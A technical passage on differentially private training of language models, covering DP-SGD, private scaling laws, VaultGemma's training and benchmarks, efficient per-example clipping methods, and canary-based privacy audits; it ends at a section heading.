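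In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to predict the next word someone will type on a phone. The network had 1.35 million parameters, and its training data came from 763,430 Reddit users, with 1,600 tokens from each. People often type the same sensitive phrase several times, so the researchers made all of a user's text the privacy unit.

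In each round, the program drew a random set of users and briefly trained a copy of the model on each user's text. It clipped each resulting change in the weights, averaged the changes and added noise. This is DP-SGD with a user's whole update in place of one example's gradient. With 100 users per round, the noise needed for a meaningful privacy guarantee destroyed the model's accuracy. With 5,000 users, the average was 50 times less sensitive to any one of them, so it needed much less noise. The private model then predicted 17.5% of words correctly at ε = 4.6, compared with 17.6% without privacy, but training it would take about 60 times as much computation.

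The researchers estimated the accuracy of private training with 5,000 users per round by training with only 100 and adding as much noise as the average over 5,000 would need. To check this shortcut, they trained one model with 1,250 users per round and another with 100 at the same noise level, and the two had almost identical accuracy throughout training.

Four years later, Anil, Kumar and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, a model 250 times as large, in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021). BERT-Large has 340 million parameters and learns by filling in words hidden from a passage. When trained without privacy, it gets about 70% of the hidden words right. The private version got 60.5% right at ε = 5.36, using batches of about two million examples.

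Batch size affected accuracy more than ε did in these experiments. With batches of 65,536, raising ε from 1.08 to 10.6 increased accuracy from 33.2% to 42.9%. At a fixed ε of 5.36, increasing the batch size from 32,768 to two million raised accuracy from 38.5% to 60.5%. Over 20,000 steps, the largest run processed about 42 billion examples, 91 times as many as the non-private model needed to reach 70% accuracy. Because gradients shrink during training while the noise stays the same, the researchers also tried increasing the batch size during training. This reached the same accuracy with 14% fewer examples.

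Anil and colleagues also found a problem specific to private training. Many layers of BERT normalize their output, so doubling all the weights in such a layer leaves its output unchanged but halves its gradients. Noise steadily enlarges the weights, which shrinks the gradients until the layer almost stops learning. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. They found this and other settings by running 30 trials on the training data, and the reported ε does not cover what those trials could leak.

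### Predicting the loss of a private model

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. For non-private training, a common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. DP-SGD changes this division because computing power can also be used for larger batches, which reduce the noise in the average gradient.

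McKenna and colleagues measured the effect on BERT models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters. They trained for up to 128,000 steps, both without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶. They then smoothed the measured losses and interpolated between them to get a function L(p, T, σ/B), which predicts the loss from the number of parameters p, the number of steps T and the noise-batch ratio σ/B. They also tried adding a noise term to the usual non-private formula, but it predicted poorly when the noise was strong.

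With this function, a developer who has N records, a target ε and a fixed computing budget can choose a configuration without training more models:

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use up the budget. Training takes about 6pBST arithmetic operations, where S is the number of tokens in each sequence.
2. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target ε, and divide it by B.
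3. Look up the predicted loss of each combination and choose the lowest.

### Smaller models and more tokens

The best size for a private model is much smaller than non-private scaling laws suggest. With 10²² operations and 100 million records, it is about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good configuration typically uses 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, counting a token each time it is repeated.

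These two findings are closely related because the number of operations is proportional to model size times tokens. A model 100 times smaller can therefore process 100 times as many tokens with the same compute budget, which makes its ratio of tokens to parameters 10,000 times higher. At 10²² operations, the ratio rises from about 17 to about 170,000, which is above the typical range because the best ratio grows with the budget. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratios resembled those at ε = 1 more than those without privacy.

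McKenna and colleagues compared their recommendations with three fixed configurations, each using 10¹⁹ operations on 10 million records:

| Model | Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

BertLarge is close to what the non-private rule would recommend, and its predicted loss was very poor at most values of ε. None of the three configurations was best at every ε. At reasonable privacy levels, a configuration chosen with the scaling law matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and could match BertLarge with less than a hundredth. Papers often choose one configuration and vary only ε, which can make DP-SGD look worse than it is.

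Many combinations came within 1% of the lowest predicted loss, so a developer can pick a smaller model that takes less compute to run after training.

### When more computing stops helping

Without privacy, a larger computing budget keeps lowering the loss. With DP-SGD, the improvement almost stops at some point unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. The table gives this point for several cases, along with the best model and its predicted loss:

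| Records | ε | Operations | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 1 million | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |

Ten times as many records lowered the loss about as much as raising ε from 4 to 64. Larger batches stop reducing the noise-batch ratio once σ is well above 1. By the Gaussian DP approximation introduced earlier, the ratio then levels off at

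σ/B ≈ √T / (Nμ).

Only more records, a larger μ or fewer steps can reduce the noise further. At the δ of 10⁻⁸ that McKenna and colleagues used, raising ε from 4 to 64 multiplies μ by about ten, which reduces the noise as much as ten times the data would. An organization that can collect more records can therefore improve its model without weakening the guarantee.

The exact budgets in the table are less certain. For 100 million records at ε = 1, the paper's main text gives around 10²⁰ operations as the point where improvement stops, while its detailed results give 5.2 × 10²¹.

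The predictions also assume that the training text never runs out. The actual runs each made less than one pass over the data, but the recommended configuration for 10 million records at ε = 4 would make about 240 passes. McKenna and colleagues suggest treating each record as a person who can supply new text every time. If training has to repeat the same text, the model may do worse than predicted.

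Another assumption is that batch size affects the loss only through the noise-batch ratio. In some tests of the smallest model, batches of 128 gave a clearly lower loss than larger batches at the same ratio, while batches of 512 to 8,192 gave similar results to one another. The researchers could not explain the lower loss at 128.

### How Google trained VaultGemma

Before 2025, the largest models trained with DP had hundreds of millions of parameters. Google then used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, whose weights it released in September 2025.

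| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1 billion |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee for each sequence | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

The training data was the 13-trillion-token collection of web pages, code and scientific articles Google had assembled for Gemma 2. Google used short sequences because they need less computing, which allowed larger batches. Each chip processed 64 groups of four sequences before each weight update. Together the chips could process up to 524,288 sequences per step, slightly more than the expected batch size, as truncated Poisson subsampling requires.

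Over the whole run, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. This is well within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. By their formula, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for non-private training, the same number of operations would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters.

Larger batches would still have helped VaultGemma. Its dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences, and its guarantee corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. For 100,000 steps, the formula above gives a minimum noise-batch ratio of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a sixteenth of the actual one. Google could therefore have reduced the noise-batch ratio considerably at the same ε, but only with much larger batches and correspondingly more compute.

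To improve the predictions, Google trained each test configuration with seven learning rates and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best rate. *VaultGemma* reports a final loss within 1% of the predicted value. The run passed over its data only about four times, so this result doesn't show that the predictions would hold for a small dataset repeated hundreds of times.

### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

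Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
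| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is largest on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts. VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3 1B. Privately fine-tuned models also had the most trouble learning facts.

Google concluded in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This fairly describes the scores, although VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. However, VaultGemma also had newer training data and a training plan based on years of research into language models, so the comparison with GPT-2 understates how much private training reduces performance. The comparison with Gemma 3 1B may overstate the reduction, because Gemma 3 1B also used a later training recipe than VaultGemma, which is based on Gemma 2's.

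### Testing whether VaultGemma memorized its data

Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from different parts of its training data. It counted a passage as exactly memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens word for word, and as approximately memorized if up to 10% of the continuation differed. It found neither. Every non-private Gemma model had detectable memorization in the same kind of test, though rates were lower in newer generations, so VaultGemma's result is not due to a newer recipe.

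Finding no cases among a million randomly chosen passages suggests a true rate below about three per million. The test covers only exact or near-exact copying in response to one kind of prompt. VaultGemma also learned less from its data overall, which could explain some of the difference in memorization. Google did not test a non-private model with an equally high loss.

According to Google, if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". The test results are consistent with this, but the formal guarantee is weaker, because at ε = 2 it allows a single sequence to make a particular answer up to 7.4 times as likely, ignoring δ.

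### How accurate its articles are

Ramesh and colleagues also gave VaultGemma and four non-private models the article-writing test described earlier. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported:

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Randomly chosen older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
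| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was significantly less accurate than all three non-private Gemma models on every set of topics. None of the three is a perfect comparison. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data but has about twice as many parameters, while Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on different data. But these two models outscored VaultGemma by similar margins, so neither size nor data alone is likely to explain the gap.

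The science results are the most discouraging for private pretraining. These Wikipedia articles were created after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2 XL's could not have. Yet the two models had almost the same average, and GPT-2 XL was slightly ahead when each topic had equal weight. Some of the underlying science is older than the articles, so GPT-2 XL could have learned it elsewhere. VaultGemma was far more accurate on AI topics, many of which did not exist when GPT-2 XL was trained, so private pretraining did teach it a good deal about recent subjects.

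Ramesh and colleagues are also pessimistic about pretraining, based on their small experiment with invented facts. But even at the lowest noise setting, the noise-batch ratio was more than 1,000 times VaultGemma's, so the experiment is weak evidence about pretraining with very large batches.

### Prospects for larger private models

As of December 2026, VaultGemma appears to be the largest openly released language model pretrained entirely with DP, though a company could have trained a larger one without releasing it. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, VaultGemma developer Sinha still used it as the example of DP working at production scale. Google's *VaultGemma model card* describes it as a pretrained model that developers can train further to follow instructions.

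McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take 10²³ operations and data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10. VaultGemma was trained with a smaller ε and more records, but its records are short sequences, and one person may have written many of them, so a similar guarantee for each person would be much harder to achieve.

Testing different learning rates also takes more compute on larger models. In ordinary training, developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and adjust it for a wider one using maximal update parametrization (μP), which keeps the size of each layer's updates appropriate to its width. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) explain why this fails when noise dominates the updates. Clipped gradients are concentrated in a few directions, while noise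 spreads over all of them and has a stronger effect on wider layers. If μP lowers the learning rate to control the noise, it also shrinks the useful part of the update.

Wang and colleagues instead keep the ratio of noise to signal in each layer the same in both models. If the large model's layers are four times as wide, the small model should train with about twice the noise multiplier at the same batch size. Input and output layers may not change width in the same way, so the method also adjusts how strongly each layer's gradients are clipped. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, learning rates chosen this way worked at least as well as those tuned separately for each model.

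## How much memory and computing time does DP-SGD need?

With efficient software, DP-SGD needs little more memory than ordinary training and takes roughly 10% to 60% longer per example. Simpler implementations can take several times as long or run out of memory, because clipping requires the length of each example's gradient. The large batches that private training uses to reduce noise often add more computing time than the slower processing of each example.

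### Why per-example gradients are expensive

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it performs the same arithmetic on many examples at once. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix. For each token t, a linear layer takes a list of d numbers, a_t, and outputs a list of m numbers. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes g_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The token's contribution to the weight gradient is a d-by-m matrix of the products of each entry of a_t with each entry of g_t.

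Ordinary training sums the gradient contributions of all tokens and all examples in one large matrix multiplication. It stores only the total, which takes the same space for a thousand examples as for one. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before summing, so it first needs the length of each of those gradients.

A program can compute gradients one example at a time, but this leaves most of the GPU idle. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* reports that this approach can slow training by up to a factor of 100. Its method sped up training by 54 to 94 times on various models with batches of 128.

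Alternatively, the program can compute every example's gradient at once and store them all. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 4 GB at four bytes per number. Gradients for 32 examples take 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on a large Nvidia A100 GPU, and a batch of 1,024 would need about 4 TB.

Developers can reduce memory use by splitting each batch into small groups. The program clips the gradients in one group, adds them to a running total, moves on to the next group and adds noise once at the end. Memory use then depends on the group size rather than the batch size. But *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reports that Opacus could not train GPT-2-large, which has 774 million weights, on a 24 GB GPU even with one example per group.

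### Ghost clipping

Clipping multiplies the gradient of example i by a factor cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where gᵢ is the gradient for all the model's weights. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the clipped sum Σ cᵢgᵢ is also the gradient of a reweighted loss:

Σ cᵢ ℓᵢ, with every cᵢ held constant.

If each example's loss is multiplied by its clipping factor, an ordinary backward pass on the total gives the sum of the clipped gradients. The program then needs only the length of each example's gradient, to compute that factor. A 2020 method for faster clipping used this idea, but still formed every example's gradient one layer at a time to measure it. In 2021, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* introduced ghost clipping, which measures the gradients of linear layers without forming them. Ghost clipping extends a 2015 method by Ian Goodfellow to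 sequences of tokens.

Take one example with T tokens (T was the number of training steps in earlier sections). Let H be its gradient for one linear layer. The entry of H in row i and column j is Σₜ aₜᵢgₜⱼ, so the squared length of H is

‖H‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Σₜ aₜᵢgₜⱼ)².

Squaring the inner sum gives one term for every pair of tokens t and s. Adding over i and j then turns the products into dot products:

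‖H‖² = Σₜₛ (aₜ·aₛ)(gₜ·gₛ).

For example, suppose two tokens have a₁ = (1, 2), a₂ = (0, 1), g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (1, 1). The gradient H has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so its squared length is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. The formula also gives 11 from the dot products, adding 5·1 for the first token paired with itself, 2·1 for each of the two mixed pairs, and 1·2 for the second token paired with itself.

A training step with ghost clipping works as follows:

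1. Run the model on a group of examples, then run a backward pass on their ordinary losses. At each layer, use a and g to compute every example's squared gradient length.
2. Add each example's squared lengths over all layers, take the square root and calculate cᵢ.
3. Run a second backward pass on the reweighted loss.
4. Once all groups are done, add the noise and update the weights.

Apart from rounding, ghost clipping produces the same update as storing and clipping every gradient, so ε does not change. In the 2021 tests, it needed about a third as much memory as Opacus and almost as little as training without privacy. However, its second backward pass takes extra time.

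### When ghost clipping stops saving memory

Ghost clipping stores two T-by-T matrices of dot products for each example, or 2T² numbers. The gradient itself has d·m numbers. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost*, point out that ghost clipping saves memory only if 2T² is smaller than d·m. The table applies this rule to a layer with d = m = 4,096:

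| Sequence length T | T² | d² | Memory for ghost clipping | Memory for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 million | 16.8 million | 8 MB | 67 MB |
| 8,192 | 67.1 million | 16.8 million | 537 MB | 67 MB |

In this layer, ghost clipping needs an eighth as much memory as forming the gradient at 1,024 tokens, but eight times as much at 8,192 tokens. The two methods use equal memory at about 2,900 tokens. By Bu and colleagues' counts, finding the gradient's length from dot products, as ghost clipping does, takes fewer operations than forming the gradient only up to 2,048 tokens.

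For each layer, their software therefore uses whichever method needs less memory. This limits the extra memory, but both methods still need a lot of memory when sequences are long and layers are wide.

LoRA's added matrices are so thin that storing their per-example gradients can take less memory than ghost clipping. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, LoRA with an inner width of 16 trains about 131,000 weights. Ghost clipping would store 4T² numbers for each example across the two thin matrices, or 4.2 million at T = 1,024 tokens, which is 32 times as many as the example's gradient has. If LoRA trains a million weights in total, the gradients of 1,024 examples take only about 4 GB.

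### Avoiding the second backward pass

In each linear layer, ordinary training performs three operations that take about the same amount of computation: computing the layer's output, the gradients it passes back, and the weight gradient. Ghost clipping repeats the last two in a second backward pass, for a total of five, and also computes the dot products.

Bu and colleagues remove this repetition with a method they call book-keeping. During the first backward pass, the program saves each layer's g and skips the unclipped weight gradient, which DP-SGD never uses. After computing the clipping factors, it multiplies each example's g by cᵢ and computes the clipped weight gradient directly. This brings the number of operations back to three, plus the dot products. Saving g takes some extra memory, but when sequences are short, it takes much less than storing per-example gradients.

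They compared the methods by fine-tuning GPT-2-large on the E2E restaurant descriptions, using one A100 GPU and sequences of about 100 tokens:

| Method | Most examples processed at once | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 29 | 85 |
| Book-keeping | 29 | 70 |
| Ghost clipping | 29 | 50 |
| Opacus, storing gradients | 5 | 16 |

Book-keeping took about 21% more time per example than non-private training, although it needs only about 3% more arithmetic at this length. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the way their code intercepts calculations in PyTorch. They calculate that at 1,000 tokens, book-keeping needs 28% more arithmetic and 35% more memory than non-private training.

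### FlashDP

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. When a program stores per-example gradients, it writes them to main memory, reads them back to compute their norms, and reads them again to clip them. These transfers can take longer than the arithmetic.

*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces these transfers by dividing each layer's calculation into blocks that fit on the chip and computing the per-example gradients there. For each example, a block sends only one number to main memory, its share of the gradient's squared length. The program adds up these numbers, then clips the gradients and sums them.

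FlashDP works only if each layer has its own clipping norm, so it speeds up a variant of DP-SGD. Standard DP-SGD clips the whole gradient, which requires its total length, and that can't be computed until the backward pass has reached the first layer. If each of 100 layers has clipping norm C, one example can move the full sum by 10C, so the noise has to be ten times as large as for a single layer. Developers can instead give each layer a clipping norm of C/10, which keeps the total at C. Per-layer clipping can also change the direction of an example's gradient, because it may shrink some layers more than others.

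The FlashDP team tested GPT-2-large on sequences of 1,024 tokens, one at a time, with per-layer clipping for all the private methods:

| Method | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 24.8 GB | 5,800 |
| FlashDP | 24.8 GB | 5,100 |
| Book-keeping | 27.3 GB | 4,000 |
| Ghost clipping, adapted | 21.7 GB | 2,700 |
| Opacus | 39.9 GB | 2,500 |

The adapted version of ghost clipping forms each layer's per-example gradients twice instead of using dot products, so its low speed is weak evidence that the original method is slow. On four A100s, FlashDP trained Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, at 90% of the speed of non-private training.

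There is less evidence on accuracy. Wang and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 with FlashDP and with standard per-layer DP-SGD, and the validation losses matched to four decimal places. This supports their claim that FlashDP changes only how the computer does the calculation. They did not compare FlashDP with clipping the whole gradient, relying instead on earlier studies that found similar accuracy for per-layer and whole-gradient clipping.

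### Estimating gradient lengths with random projections

*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DP-SGD-RC, that saves memory on long sequences by estimating each gradient's length. The method multiplies every g_t by a random matrix R with m rows and k columns, which shortens g_t from m numbers to k. It then combines the shortened lists with the inputs a_t to get the product HR, which has only d·k entries. If the entries of R are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/k, the squared length of HR equals that of H on average.

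The researchers used k = 32. For the layer in the earlier table, at 8,192 tokens, the shortened lists have about 262,000 numbers per example, compared with 16.8 million for the gradient. Memory grows in proportion to T instead of T².

#### How random estimates affect privacy

The estimated gradient length is sometimes too low, so a gradient can still be longer than the limit C after clipping. If the estimate is 10% below the true length, the clipped gradient can have length 1.11C. One record can then move the sum by more than C, and the standard calculation would give an ε that is too small.

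Ullah and colleagues treat the sensitivity as a random variable, equal to C times the true length divided by the estimated length. Its distribution depends on the private gradient. Estimates are least reliable when the gradient matrix has only one independent direction. In that case, with k = 32, the standard deviation of the estimated squared length is 25% of the true value. If the gradient is spread over many directions, the errors partly cancel.

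Since the guarantee must hold for every record, the researchers derived a distribution that covers the worst case over all possible gradients. Their privacy accountant calculates the attacker's error rates for each possible sensitivity, averages them over this distribution, and combines the results across training steps. The analysis allows for an attacker who knows how far off each estimate was.

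The correction is small. In one run with ε = 0.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier had to rise by about 7%, from 4.073 to 4.354. A more accurate estimator, Hutch++, reduced the error in the lengths by about a factor of ten. It still needed the same amount of noise, because the current proof assumes that the attacker knows part of Hutch++'s calculation.

#### Measured savings

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sequences of 4,096 tokens. For the model's largest type of linear layer, DP-SGD-RC reduced peak memory by 39% compared with forming per-example gradients one layer at a time. It also cut the arithmetic for finding gradient lengths by 98%. They measured each layer separately, so the saving for a whole training run could be smaller.

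DP-SGD-RC was about as accurate as DP-SGD. At ε = 2, it answered 61.31% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, compared with 61.35% for DP-SGD. The model trained without privacy scored 61.06%, so any harm from clipping or noise would be hard to detect on this test. On summaries of US legislation, DP-SGD-RC had a word-overlap score of 0.480, slightly below 0.483 for DP-SGD and 0.493 without privacy.

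Zeroth-order methods, covered in a later section, save more memory by avoiding the backward pass altogether.

### The cost of larger batches

All of these techniques reduce the memory or computing time needed to process each example, but they do not reduce the number of examples. Private training needs large batches, which increase that number. If the number of steps stays the same, a batch 16 times as large takes 16 times as much computing.

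Liu and colleagues used batches 16 times as large for their private ContinuousBench runs as for the non-private ones, and the private runs took about 5.3 times as much computing. This implies that the private runs had about a third as many steps, if each example needed roughly the same amount of computing in both cases.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes GPT-2-large on 42,000 examples at the speeds that Bu and colleagues measured. Three epochs without privacy would take about 25 minutes, while ten epochs of DP-SGD with book-keeping would take about 100 minutes. The private run would take four times as long mostly because it has 3.3 times as many epochs; clipping makes each epoch only about 1.2 times as long.

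In pretraining, the difference can be far greater, as in the largest private BERT run, which used 91 times as many examples. Using more machines can shorten training time, because they can process different parts of a batch at once, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

### What Opacus and JAX-Privacy support

Opacus originally stored per-example gradients. It now also offers ghost clipping and the 2020 method, under the name fast gradient clipping. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes how Opacus can also split a model across several GPUs, so that no single GPU has to hold all of it. PyTorch also encourages developers to save memory by training with 16-bit numbers. Low-precision arithmetic needs care in private training, as the bug in the RGP code showed.

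*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's library for JAX, a competing system for numerical computing. Google used the library to pretrain VaultGemma and to fine-tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. It covers batch selection, clipping, noise, privacy accounting and auditing. It can also pad Poisson batches to a few fixed sizes so that JAX doesn't have to recompile the training program for every new batch size.

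JAX-Privacy avoids ghost clipping, which needs special code for each type of layer and is hard to check for errors. Instead, developers choose how many per-example gradients to compute at once, from one to the whole batch. Easy checking matters because mistakes in private training may go unnoticed. If the program adds too little noise, for instance, the model learns better. The library's clipping function therefore reports the sensitivity it enforces to help developers set the noise to match.

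McKenna and colleagues compared the libraries on a consumer GPU with 12 GB of memory. The table gives examples per second for transformers, the type of network used in language models, with each library's speed as a share of ordinary training in the same system:

| Weights | JAX, no privacy | JAX-Privacy | PyTorch, no privacy | Opacus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2,691 | 1,826 (68%) | 1,683 | 1,084 (64%) |
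| About 10 million | 489 | 367 (75%) | 312 | 201 (64%) |
| About 100 million | 60 | 37 (62%) | 38 | Not reported |

JAX-Privacy was much faster than Opacus on the two smaller models, but most of its lead came from JAX, which was also faster in non-private training. The researchers ran both libraries with their default settings, so the test does not show how fast Opacus would be with ghost clipping. Even the largest model tested is about a tenth the size of VaultGemma.

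## Does the protection hold when models are attacked?

Attackers who see only the finished language model have recovered little about the training data when developers use DP-SGD at common values of ε. An attacker who sees every noisy gradient can come much closer to the limit that the privacy accountant calculates. One 2026 benchmark reports attacks that succeed more often than a valid guarantee allows, which suggests a fault in the benchmark's tests or training.

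### How an audit produces a lower bound

Auditors create artificial records, called canaries, and plant some of them in the training data. After training, they attack the model to find out which canaries it was trained on. The attack's error rates give a lower bound on ε, as in the audits of shuffled training.

The conversion rearranges the inequality between the true and false positive rates:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

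Suppose an attacker detects a canary in 40% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that don't. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1.

Auditors can only estimate these rates, so they use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. If an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack never makes a mistake, the true FPR could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The audit then can't prove a lower bound on ε above about 5.8, however large the true ε is.

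Training thousands of language models for one audit is rarely affordable. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe a cheaper method that Thomas Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023. It plants many canaries in a single training run:

1. Flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
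3. Score every canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "included" for the best scores and "excluded" for the worst, and make no guess about the rest.

Under DP with a negligible δ, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1+e^ε). If 90 out of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least about 1.6 at 95% confidence. If all 100 are correct, the bound rises to about 3.5.

This method discards information because it reduces each score to a yes-or-no guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. The attacker sees every noisy gradient, measures how far it points in the direction of a canary's gradient, and adds up these measurements over the training run. The total is mostly noise if the canary was left out of training, and including the canary adds its clipped gradients to the total. The totals for included and excluded canaries each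 approximately follow a bell curve, and the auditor calculates ε from the centers and widths of the two curves.

On an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, this audit found an ε of at least 6.7. Two earlier one-run methods found lower bounds of 4.7 and 3.3. The 6.7 result relies on the bell-curve approximation and on artificial canary gradients that always have the full length C.

### How close the calculated ε comes to real leakage

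How well the protection holds depends on what the attacker can see and control. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that researchers have found lower bounds within about 30% of the proven ε under several sets of assumptions, including some in which the attacker saw only the final model. But Boglioni and colleagues point out that these final-model audits gave the attacker other powers, such as inserting made-up gradients or choosing unusually vulnerable starting weights. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model can't insert gradients or choose the starting weights.

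The bounds are lower for language models and a more realistic attacker. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audited ε of about 1 for a model with a proven ε of 4. The attacker could not train reference models, insert gradients or see intermediate versions of the model. The model may leak less than the proof allows, or the attack may have been too weak to find the leakage.

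Better canaries can raise the lower bound without changing the training method. Boglioni and colleagues calculated how small changes to each pixel of a canary image would affect an audit, and adjusted the images to make them easier to detect. They designed the canaries using a small network trained without privacy, but the same canaries worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD. In some settings, the audited ε was more than twice as high as with standard canaries.

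Modi and colleagues lowered the audited ε instead. Their method ranks records by how unusual they look and leaves the most unusual ones out of training. A record's score can depend on the other records only through the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same. The filter reduced the audited ε in every test with planted examples, sometimes to about 0, with little loss of accuracy. It also helped against planted examples designed to get past it.

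This audit result doesn't show that the true ε is close to 0. A filter that removes most canaries improves the result of an audit, but that result gives little information about the records that remain. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either their method leaks less than the theory predicts or current audits miss some of the leakage.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that tuning DP-SGD's settings for the best utility at a fixed ε often increases measured leakage. Two models with the same guarantee can therefore differ in how well they resist known attacks.

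### Stronger canaries for language models

A good text canary must be unusual enough to stand out but ordinary enough for the model to learn. Random tokens stand out most, but LoRA may not have the capacity to memorize them. The canaries in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* repeat a pair of tokens that never appear next to each other in the real data. On a small model trained without privacy, they raised the attack's true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

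In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the canaries. They prompted Gemma 3 12B for text resembling emails from the former energy company Enron, at sampling temperatures between 0.8 and 3. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often, so the text becomes stranger. Because the method doesn't use the private emails, auditors can read the canaries and repeat them in the training data without putting anyone's real text at greater risk.

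The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails with 3,000 canaries included and kept another 3,000 out. They ran two attacks:

- For membership inference, they calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of each canary.
- For reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten. They subtracted the successes on excluded canaries, since the model can guess some endings from ordinary language patterns.

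With LoRA, the new canaries gave considerably stronger results than earlier types in both membership inference and reconstruction. The canaries memorized best were less predictable when LoRA had more trainable weights. Reconstruction worked best with more predictable canaries than membership inference did.

The researchers report membership inference as an estimate of μ. With this number of canaries, a perfect attack would give an estimate of 7.17, far above the 1.67 that Gaussian noise allows at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their main results come from models trained without DP, so these results show that the test is sensitive, but not how well DP-SGD resists the attack.

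They also developed an audit for synthetic text, in which the auditor fine-tunes a second model on the generated text and attacks that model with the original canaries. This can detect small influences spread over thousands of generated texts, which a search for copied phrases would miss. It was more sensitive than earlier audits of synthetic text.

### Secrets that appear many times

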